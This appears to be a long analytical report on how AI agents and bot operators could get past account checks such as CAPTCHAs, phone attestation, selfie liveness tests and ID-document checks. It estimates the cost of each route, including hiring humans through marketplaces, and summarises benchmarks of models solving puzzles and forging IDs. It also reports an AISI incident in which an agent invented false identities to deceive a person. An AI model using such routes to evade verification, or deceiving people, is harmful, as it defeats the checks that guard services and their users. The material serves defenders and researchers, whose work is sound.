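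The model had a lot of help from a researcher, who carried out its browser commands by hand and at one point replaced its reasoning with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. It still failed, because the last puzzle expired before it submitted the answer. The worker had taken about five minutes on the puzzle, and the model then stopped to leave a review and a tip. A short time limit is therefore some defence against a casual relay, but less against a worker who is already waiting at a screen.

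A selfie check is harder to delegate to a stranger. A hired worker can pass a liveness check, but their face won't match the customer's licence, so they have to open the account in their own name. The agent then depends on an account that the worker could probably reclaim by showing their face again. The customer can avoid this problem by taking the selfie herself, which takes a few seconds and costs almost nothing, and then handing the session back to her agent.

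### Software that hires people

An agent without a willing customer can look for a worker online. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, advertises more than 787,000 profiles and lets agents hire people through a software connection. An agent can search the profiles, post a task, choose an applicant and arrange payment, according to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*. The marketplace adds an 18% fee when it holds the payment until the work is done. Its terms make the agent's human or corporate client responsible for what the agent does.

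Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks publicly listed on the marketplace on 20 February. Posters had submitted 99 of them, or 32.7%, through software channels. People can use those channels too, and an agent working through an ordinary browser would look like a person, so this figure isn't a reliable measure of how many tasks came from AI agents. The marketplace's own labels don't help much, since they described the posters of all 99 tasks as human. In a later count of 779 offers, 72 were labelled AI and 676 human, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*.

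A few of the tasks in the February sample involved getting past sign-up checks:

- Email accounts: posters offered $12 to $15 for each new account, and one such task drew 87 applications.
- Financial accounts: one poster offered $150 for each verified account, and 35 people applied.
- Cryptocurrency exchanges: posters offered $3 to $5 to people who registered through a referral link and completed the KYC checks.

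The last price looks low for an identity check, but the posters probably wanted the referral bonus and may never have received the account.

These are all advertised prices, and by the study's counts, recorded hires had filled only 0.8% to 2.4% of the 12,049 places on offer. According to Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, a *Wired* writer who signed up got no offers at $20 an hour or at $5, and the tasks he found were mostly publicity for AI companies. Work can also get done without a recorded hire. One of the two researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof. The poster got the follow but never accepted the application or paid.

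The evidence that agents can hire people for legitimate work is better. Andon Labs, which lets AI agents run a shop and a café, gave an agent named Bengt a phone and a camera and asked it to get a gym assembled. The agent found a worker online, gave him instructions by phone, watched his progress and paid him, according to *Towards a happy future with AI employers*. It didn't tell him that it was an AI, though he guessed from its voice. Fortune (2026) reports that another of the company's agents advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. None of these jobs required the worker to pass an identity check on an agent's behalf. Some people who would assemble a gym would refuse to pass a check for an agent, and others would want more money.

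Marketplaces could refuse some of these tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as looking for requests to create accounts, which flagged 52 of the 303 tasks with one false alarm. But they wrote the rules after labelling the same tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, especially once posters learned which words to avoid.

### A formula for one pass

A simple formula shows what an operator pays to get through a phone check:

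cost per pass = (device price ÷ passes before the device is blocked + running cost) ÷ success rate

If some attempts fail, the number of passes in the brackets has to include the failed attempts, because the service may count them toward the limit too.

Kushnir gives $30 as the price of a suitable phone without citing a source. Friendly Captcha, another competitor of Google's, traces the figure to a commenter on the forum Hacker News. The other inputs here, a running cost of $0.05 per attempt and a 100% success rate, are illustrative.

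| Passes per phone | Phone cost per pass | Running cost | Total per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.15 |
| 30 | $1.00 | $0.05 | $1.05 |
| 3 | $10.00 | $0.05 | $10.05 |

The limit on passes per phone affects the cost of each pass much more than the phone's price does. Cutting the limit from 300 passes to three makes each pass 67 times as expensive. If only half the attempts succeeded, every total in the table would double. With the $50 circuit boards from HUMAN's farm, each pass would cost $0.22 at a limit of 300 and $16.72 at a limit of three.

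Kushnir argues that a professional bot farm can treat phones as a fixed cost that hardly disrupts its business, whereas Google argues that its challenge makes large-scale automation uneconomic. Kushnir is probably right if each phone can pass the challenge 300 times, but a limit of three would probably make Google right about many kinds of abuse. Google hasn't published a limit, so outsiders can't tell which case applies.

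A service can't set the limit per phone too low, because honest people have to pass too. Few people open more than two or three accounts at the same bank, so a bank could refuse a fourth new account from one phone without blocking many honest customers. But a person may face web challenges many times a year on different sites, so a lifetime limit of three would soon lock out ordinary visitors.

Daily limits are gentler on honest users, but they mainly slow an operator down. A phone that can pass ten times a day and lasts 100 days provides 1,000 passes at $0.08 each. The same limit works much better against a scalper who needs every pass on the day of a single sale. The phone then provides only ten useful passes, at $3.05 each, unless the scalper can sell or rent it to someone else afterwards.

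### Counting requires recognition

To enforce a per-device limit, someone has to recognize a returning phone even after its owner clears the browser or reinstalls an app, and preferably after a full reset. If each service keeps its own count, an operator can use up a phone's passes at one service and then move on to the next.

Many platforms text a code to each new user, so a seller of fake accounts needs a supply of working phone numbers, which come from SIM cards. Anton Dek, a Cambridge researcher who studies this market, says one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover the cost of the card on popular apps and profit from the others, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

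In October 2025, European police broke up a network that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. They seized 1,200 devices that each hold many SIM cards, along with 40,000 active cards, according to The Record's *European police bust network selling thousands of phone numbers to scammers* (2025). TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* puts the number of fake accounts at more than 49 million. That would be over 1,200 accounts per seized card, although the network had presumably used up other cards before the raid.

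If services shared a count of each phone's passes, an operator couldn't start again from zero at each one, but the services would need a common way to recognise phones. Two banks can't do this by comparing attestation keys, because newer Android phones use a different key for each app. Google and Apple are better placed to count passes because they certify the keys. But to refuse a phone's 301st pass, a company has to link it to the first 300, so a strict limit is hard to impose without raising Kushnir's complaint about privacy. Even with Apple's anonymous tokens, Apple has to recognise the phone that collects them.

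Kushnir and Friendly Captcha both sell an alternative called proof of work, in which the visitor's browser has to complete a calculation before it can continue. This puts a price on each pass without identifying anyone. If every calculation is equally hard, a bot farm's costs rise in proportion to the number of passes, not exponentially as both companies say. A site could make the costs rise faster by giving heavy users harder calculations, but it would then have to recognise those users. The calculation also has to be short enough for an honest visitor's old phone, so the price of each pass is very low. If a rented processor core costs 5 cents an hour, three seconds of work costs about four thousandths of a cent.

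### The cheapest accepted route

If a service accepts several routes, an attacker can avoid the one it has made expensive and pay for the cheapest one that works. The table compares the phone with some other ways of getting an account or passing a check.

| Route | Price | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| A paid worker solves a picture puzzle | From $0.001 | Old market price that Mehta and Deshkumar cite |
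| $30 phone, 300 passes | $0.15 | Illustrative |
| Text message code for a US account | $0.26 | Average in the University of Cambridge index |
| $30 phone, 3 passes | $10.05 | Illustrative |
| A hired worker opens an email account | $12–15 | Advertised offers, before fees |
| Ready-made account with some history | $20 | Estimate by Elizen and colleagues |
| A hired worker opens a verified financial account | $150 | One advertised offer |

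Suppose a website lowers its limit from 300 passes per phone to three but still lets visitors solve a picture puzzle instead, as Google does. A pass by phone now costs $10.05, but an attacker who chooses the puzzle still pays a tenth of a cent. The puzzle price comes from a 2010 study and may have changed, but it would have to rise about ten-thousandfold before the phone became cheaper.

An attacker's costs add up only when the service requires every check. A bank that requires both a phone and a face might cost an attacker $10.05 for the phone and $15 for a worker, or about $25. If the bank also offers a video call to people whose phones fail, the worker can take the call instead, and the attacker pays only $15. Buying an existing account avoids the sign-up checks, and DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026) reports that the number of websites openly selling such accounts has continued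 to grow.

The Cambridge index is the best evidence of what attackers pay, though it covers only text message codes, not device or face checks. It tracks prices in 197 countries on more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). In the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan. In the phone model, a $30 phone would have to last for about 143 passes to match the American price and about six to match the Japanese price.

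The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID requirements. Demand may also differ between countries, but the gap is good evidence that a physical requirement can raise the price of a false account nearly fiftyfold.

The cost of a working code also depends on the seller's success rate. When the Cambridge team tried to verify false American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90% with another. If both charged the average American price for every attempt, including failures, a working code would cost $1.24 from the first and at most $0.29 from the second. The team attributes much of the difference to virtual numbers, which many platforms now recognise and block. Numbers on physical SIM cards are much harder to distinguish from an ordinary customer's.

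### A million accounts or one

At 300 passes per phone, a million false accounts would require 3,334 phones and cost about $150,000. At three passes per phone, they would require 333,334 phones and cost just over $10 million. Cambridge found that verification for several large platforms sells for around ten cents, so a seller who had to pay $10.05 for each phone check would lose nearly $10 per account. A strict limit on passes can therefore make these sales unprofitable even if the service detects no fakes, provided that it offers no cheaper way to verify.

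An agent that needs only one account isn't affected by the limit. Its operator pays $30.05 for a phone and one pass, whether the limit is three passes per phone or 300, and keeps the phone. A hired worker may cost less. In the 2023 test, the TaskRabbit bill was $28.64, and a $15 task on RentAHuman would cost $17.70 with the fee. These sums would deter someone who wants an account to post advertisements, but would hardly deter someone who expects to move thousands of dollars through it.

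Delay can matter more than money to such an agent, but it rarely stops it. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, relays an account of one of Anthropic's most powerful models going back and forth over which shape didn't match the others for so long that the challenge expired and it had to start again. That would be far too slow for someone trying to open a million accounts, but an agent that needs only one can try again or pay someone to choose the shape.

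A service can make each account more expensive to run by repeating the check later. If a bank requires the original phone to sign every payment, the operator has to keep that phone running. If it also asks for a selfie before each large transfer, a hired worker has to be available every time and can demand more money once the account holds something valuable. Honest customers also have to pick up their phones each time, which removes part of the reason for having an agent.

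## What multimodal models can do against each check

An operator whose agent can pass a check by itself doesn't have to pay for a phone or a hired worker. To solve a picture puzzle, the agent has to see accurately and click in the right place. To pass a selfie check, it has to generate a convincing face, and if the check asks for a random gesture, that face has to make the gesture in live video. None of these skills lets the agent forge an attestation, but a model that is good at finding software flaws might get around one.

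### Picture puzzles

Researchers have measured puzzle solving more thoroughly than the other abilities. The benchmark *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight models on ten types of simulated puzzle, from distorted text to jigsaws. The model looks at a web page, clicks or drags, and looks again until it submits an answer or runs out of time.

The table shows how often the three best models succeeded.

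| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page, all ten types | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Cluttered page, all ten types | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Clean page, the five types that have harder versions | 97.8% | 73.7% | 79.2% |
| Harder versions of those five | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Clean page, the eight types that have action rules | 88.0% | 71.3% | 65.8% |
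| The same eight, with valid actions also required | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved eight of the ten types at least 96% of the time. It did worse at clicking icons in a given order (55.5%) and rearranging a board (63%). The other five models averaged between 9.4% and 58.2%, so a site's exposure to agents depended heavily on the model they used.

In the last row, a right answer counts only if the agent's recorded clicks and drags also follow the puzzle's rules, such as clicking near the centre of a target or dragging a piece continuously across the page. Claude Opus 4.6 restored scrambled tiles 96.5% of the time on a clean page, but never in a way that met these rules.

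Vision explains little of this drop, since the puzzle types are the same. A developer could presumably change how an agent moves the pointer without waiting for a better model, so failures where the agent finds the right answer but fails on pointer movement may not last. Real services may also check other signals, and Song and colleagues don't try to reproduce a working bot detector. The rules still wouldn't stop an agent that can keep trying. With three independent attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 would get through about 56% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 83%.

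Small differences in the table mean little. For example, GPT-5.4 aligned a slider correctly in 68.5% of attempts on clean pages but in every attempt on cluttered ones, although clutter shouldn't make the task easier.

All three models are also out of date. Their developers have since released Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which the benchmark doesn't cover. The newer models probably do better, at least on clean pages. But Schneier relayed an account of a powerful Anthropic model comparing shapes until the challenge expired, which suggests that a puzzle can still take a strong model a long time.

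### New puzzles and better solvers

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that older puzzles are easy for agents because they break down into small steps. In one called Bingo, the visitor swaps two squares to complete a row. An agent can take a screenshot, write down what each square contains, work through the possible swaps and click twice, checking each step before taking the next. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved Bingo 80% to 90% of the time, and an animal-picking puzzle every time.

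Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle that depend more on memory, timing, motion or precise dragging. People solved nearly all of them, while the agents succeeded on their first attempt less than 10% of the time. In one jigsaw-like puzzle, an agent scrolled the page but never dragged a piece, then pressed submit on its sixth step. Taking more steps or reasoning for longer rarely helped.

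Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the puzzles. They tested candidate types on a model and on people, and kept the ones that people could solve and agents couldn't. Puzzles chosen this way will look strong against the models of the day. The models were also older than the ones in HLL, so the low scores may no longer have held by the time the paper was published at a conference in 2026.

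A second new design hides the answer in movement. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 puzzles, each a three-second looping video of drifting dots with six possible answers. Some of the dots form a short text, a rotating object or a person performing an action. They stand out only because they move differently from the background, so a still frame shows almost nothing useful. People chose correctly 99.6% of the time, and the best agent 16.8%, about the same as guessing.

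The agents viewed the page through screenshots, which don't contain the answer. The result is good evidence about agents that work this way, but weaker evidence about a model that watches continuous video. It also doesn't cover attackers who write software to track the dots. The researchers present the gap as a property of current agents and don't claim that it is permanent.

Even an agent that sees nothing in the dots has a one-in-six chance of guessing each puzzle correctly. With four independent guesses, it would have a 52% chance of getting at least one right. Liu and colleagues argue that a defence is failing badly if machines pass half the time, and that the machines' success rate needs to be close to zero. Requiring two correct answers in a row would cut a guesser's chance of passing to about 2.8%. If people's errors are also independent, the share of people who fail would rise from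 0.4% to about 0.8%, which most sites could accept.

In *CaptchaAgent*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their own solving software with a commercial browser agent on 20 types of puzzle, using the same three models for both. Their software's success rate was 21.3 to 25.8 percentage points higher. A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with the software around it, and a site that watches only for new models could miss a large improvement in the software.

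Models still had trouble with exact counting, judging distances and angles, and doing steps in the right order. Every model in HLL also had trouble clicking icons in order, which makes the problem with ordering more likely to be a real weakness than a quirk of one test.

A site might respond to a successful solver by altering its pictures. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, tested how long that would help against a solver that learns from the puzzles it encounters. Before any alterations, the solver recognised 85.4% of pictures across 16 kinds of object. That figure appears to count single pictures, not whole puzzles, which often contain nine pictures.

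The researchers then altered the pictures to fool the faster of the solver's two components, whose accuracy fell from 83% to zero. The slower component still worked, and training on its answers brought the faster one back to 65%. In a simulated year with new alterations every month, the solver recovered each time. A bot that suddenly starts failing on a site may therefore recover, though the researchers didn't test this against a live service.

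These results matter for device checks because Google's QR code and hand gesture checks still use ordinary puzzles as a fallback. Google could strengthen the phone challenge by improving the fallback puzzle, without changing anything on the phone. A puzzle made of moving dots would still need an alternative for blind visitors, and an agent could request that alternative too.

### Invented faces and documents

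Opening an account usually requires showing your face and an identity document. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results from *RepliBench*, which measures the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet, including getting access to money. In the identity task, the agent had to fabricate a selfie and a photograph of a matching identity document that would fool a simple simulated KYC system.

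The models failed this task completely. They often wrote code that drew a crude card. Sometimes they used an image generator instead, or generated part of the card and drew the rest with code. AISI noted that better image generation had become available since the test and expected later models to score substantially higher.

AISI's later results don't make clear whether they did. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives scores for 11 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The report doesn't score the identity task separately, and the task may not be among the 11 groups. Even if it is, a model could fail it every time and still average 91% by succeeding at everything else. AISI also warns that its tasks are simplified versions of the real ones.

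In January 2026, Vinogradov tested document forgery more directly in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026), examining the output of several families of publicly available image models as a document expert would. The models could imitate a document's general appearance, but not the traces of how a genuine one is made. Manufacturers use special paper or plastic, several printing methods and sometimes laser engraving, each of which leaves its own fine texture. Some security inks also contain grains that glitter under ordinary light, which a model misses if it copies only the overall pattern.

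Vinogradov concludes that people may overestimate the risk of forgeries that would satisfy a forensic examination. That is plausible, but a bank's software may apply a much lower standard. It usually receives a compressed phone photo, which may lose fine printing textures even when the licence is genuine. Vinogradov judged selected examples himself rather than submitting them to a verification system, so the study provides no pass rate. He also used simple prompts with no extra training, and a determined forger could do more.

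*From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey of attacks on identity documents, lists reported cases of AI-generated documents passing automated KYC checks. It also mentions someone who pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 such documents.

Vinogradov doubts that the underground services in this trade rely mainly on AI. From public samples, he thinks they mostly use ordinary image editing to put new names and portraits into templates based on real documents. Both accounts could be right, because a document can be called "AI-generated" when a model made only the portrait. The distinction matters less for judging agents than for judging image models, since template editing is also done entirely on a computer. The early models tested in RepliBench did badly at a cruder version of this editing.

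A human reviewer may not be much help with these pictures. Vinogradov points out that most people have a lifetime's practice with faces but almost none with identity documents, so they spot a poorly faked face more easily than a poorly faked licence. A bank that has staff review doubtful applications therefore needs reviewers trained in identity documents.

Agents may also invent people without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* from August 2026 describes an agent that created false online identities to deceive a real person during a cybersecurity test with some safety filters off.

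RepliBench's identity task required only still pictures, so an agent that passed it would also have to handle the head turns and other prompts that many real services use.

### Video that answers a prompt

Until recently, a fake that could follow random instructions needed a person controlling it, like the volunteers in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*. An agent working alone would have to generate the whole person, fast enough to keep up with the check.

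Several systems from 2026 generate live video of people who act on instructions. Their makers built them for entertainment and conversation, not for passing identity checks.

*InteractiveAvatar* (Song, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an avatar that responds to what a user says. If the user asks what time it is, for example, a language model infers that the avatar should look at its watch, and a video model shows it doing so. Turning an instruction into a suitable movement is also the first step in responding to a liveness prompt.

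*Video = World + Event Stream* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can show a person performing almost any action that a short phrase can describe. One example is covering the mouth in surprise, which resembles a gesture that some liveness checks request. The model responds in about 0.2 seconds, or about 0.55 seconds if the network adds 0.35. The video runs at 25 frames a second but is fairly small, at 640 by 368 pixels.

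*Vidu S2* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) generates sharper video, at 720p and 25 to 42 frames a second. The webcams in the gesture study recorded 720p at 30 frames a second, so generated video can now match an ordinary webcam in resolution and frame rate. A user can change the instructions while the video runs, or supply a new picture of an object for the character to pick up. A related model replaces the person in a live video with someone else while keeping the original movements.

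Whether this is fast enough depends on the kind of prompt. The table compares three checks with a model that takes 0.2 seconds to respond.

| Check | Time available | Fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture on request | Genuine sessions typically took 3.1 seconds | Yes |
| Eyes following a moving dot | In simulation, an extra delay of 0.05 to 0.075 seconds exposed most fakes | No |
| Coloured light on the face | Less than the time a camera takes to record one picture, about 0.017 seconds | No |

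The generator can produce gestures with time to spare, even with the network delay. A time limit strict enough to remove that margin would also shut out genuine customers.

The eye-tracking figures come from Kably's simulation. Today's conversational video, at 0.2 seconds, is still well within the range the simulation could detect.

Coloured light gives a forger even less time to respond, but the forger may not have to generate a new picture for each flash. Adding a tint or a small reflection to an existing video takes much less computation than generating a person, as Guo and colleagues warned about shapes in the eye. The speed of a video generator is therefore only a rough guide to how long these two checks will remain effective.

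A fake must also make the right movements, as well as being fast enough. None of the three video papers tested its system on a liveness check, so it isn't known how reliably the generated people would do this. A bank's software may require the head to turn left by a certain angle, and a generated person who turns right or stops too early will fail. A generator that got each gesture right 90% of the time would complete six in a row only 53% of the time, if its errors were independent. That success rate would be high enough for a fraudster who can try again, though inconvenient for a customer using an agent.

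The video also has to pass a detector, and the face has to keep matching the photograph on the licence. Detectors might do well at first, since the flicker that Harraq measured revealed older fakes made from one photograph. Newer generators may not leave the same flicker, and a bank would need to test its detector on them to find out.

An agent would then have to read the instruction on the screen, pass it to the video model and deliver the result through a virtual camera, all within a few seconds. Each step works separately, but the video papers don't combine them. It is therefore reasonable to infer that an agent could pass a gesture check without a performer, but none of these studies has measured this.

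### Flaws in the phone's software

Better images don't help an agent forge an attestation, but the attestation's signature depends on software, which has bugs. A model that reads code well could search for those bugs even if it can't process images.

The mistake could be in the secure hardware's software, which writes the attestation, or in Android, which an attacker might take over after a clean start. It could also be an oversight in an ordinary feature, like the multiple-exposure mode that Horshack used on Nikon's camera. A model could look for such oversights by going through a device's features and checking what each one allows.

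A flaw can also be much more valuable than a solved puzzle. An agent has to solve a new puzzle for each visit, but it may be able to exploit one flaw on every phone with the same software until the owners install a fix.

AISI's tests suggest that models are getting better at this kind of work. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they later reached 50%. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. AISI measures the length of a task by how long a human expert would need, and estimates that the length models can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling about every eight months.

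The tasks include finding vulnerabilities in code and getting past cryptographic checks, both of which an attack on attestation might involve. But AISI measured performance on its own test systems, not on the software inside a phone's secure hardware. That software is harder to study because manufacturers keep much of it private, and an attacker would normally need a phone to test a suspected flaw. The figures show that the relevant skill is growing, but not that a model has broken attestation.

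The same skill is useful to phone makers, who have the source code and can search it for flaws before an attacker does. The danger is a flaw that an attacker finds first and uses sparingly, because Google would see little unusual activity.

### Robots holding phones

Some checks seem to require a person to handle a device. For example, someone has to point a phone at the screen and press two buttons to scan Google's QR code.

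None of the studies described here tested a robot on a phone check. A simulation would leave out many of the ways a real phone can slip, tilt or fail to register a touch. A robot that succeeds at a general task also might not be able to hold a camera at the right distance from a small code and then press the right part of a touchscreen.

A selfie adds another difficulty because the robot has no human face. It would have to point the phone at a screen or a mask, which is an ordinary presentation attack on the liveness check, and better dexterity wouldn't make the fake face more convincing.

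An operator rarely needs a robot, because a phone on a stand can face a computer screen permanently and software can press the phone's buttons, as it did in HUMAN's phone farm. Hiring a person for a few minutes is also likely to be cheaper than buying a humanoid robot.

Robots might be more useful against checks that measure movement, such as the accelerometer test by Rantahalvari and colleagues, which detected phones that lay still. A robot arm could keep the phone moving, but it might move more smoothly than a hand, or its motors might vibrate in a distinctive pattern.

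### A complete check

None of these studies tests a frontier agent (one that uses the most capable models of its time) against a full attested camera check. Such a test would require a valid attestation from a genuine phone, a live response to random prompts and a face that matches a document, all in the same session. RepliBench's identity task included the face and the document but no phone or live video, while the puzzle benchmarks included live interaction but no hardware or faces.

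Results for the separate parts can't simply stand in for the missing test. An agent with perfect video still fails if the server requires an attestation the agent can't produce, and one running on a genuine phone may pass the attestation but be unable to replace the camera's picture without modifying the phone.

In the table below, "measured" means researchers tested models on that kind of check. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the check works or from a test of something similar, and "untested" means the evidence is inconclusive. A dash means the ability has no obvious relevance to the check.

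| Check | Seeing and clicking | Making still pictures | Making live video | Finding software flaws | Controlling a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture puzzle | Often passes (measured) | – | – | – | – |
| Moving-dot puzzle | No better than guessing (measured) | – | – | – | – |
| QR code scan | Not enough without a phone (inferred) | – | – | Might fake the phone's evidence (untested) | Might aim and press (untested) |
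| Photograph of a document | – | Models failed in 2025 (measured); newer ones might pass (untested) | – | – | – |
| Passive selfie check | – | Might pass (untested) | Might pass (untested) | – | Might hold up a mask (untested) |
| Random gestures | Can read the instruction (inferred) | – | Fast enough (inferred); might look real (untested) | – | – |
| Coloured light or moving dot | – | – | Too slow if it generates every frame (inferred) | Might reveal the sequence early (untested) | – |
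| Camera timing or phone movement | – | – | – | Could help falsify the readings (inferred) | Might move like a hand (untested) |
| Device attestation | – | – | – | Could produce a false statement (inferred) | – |
| Signed camera picture | – | Could appear on a screen in front of the lens (inferred) | – | Could get a false picture signed (inferred) | – |
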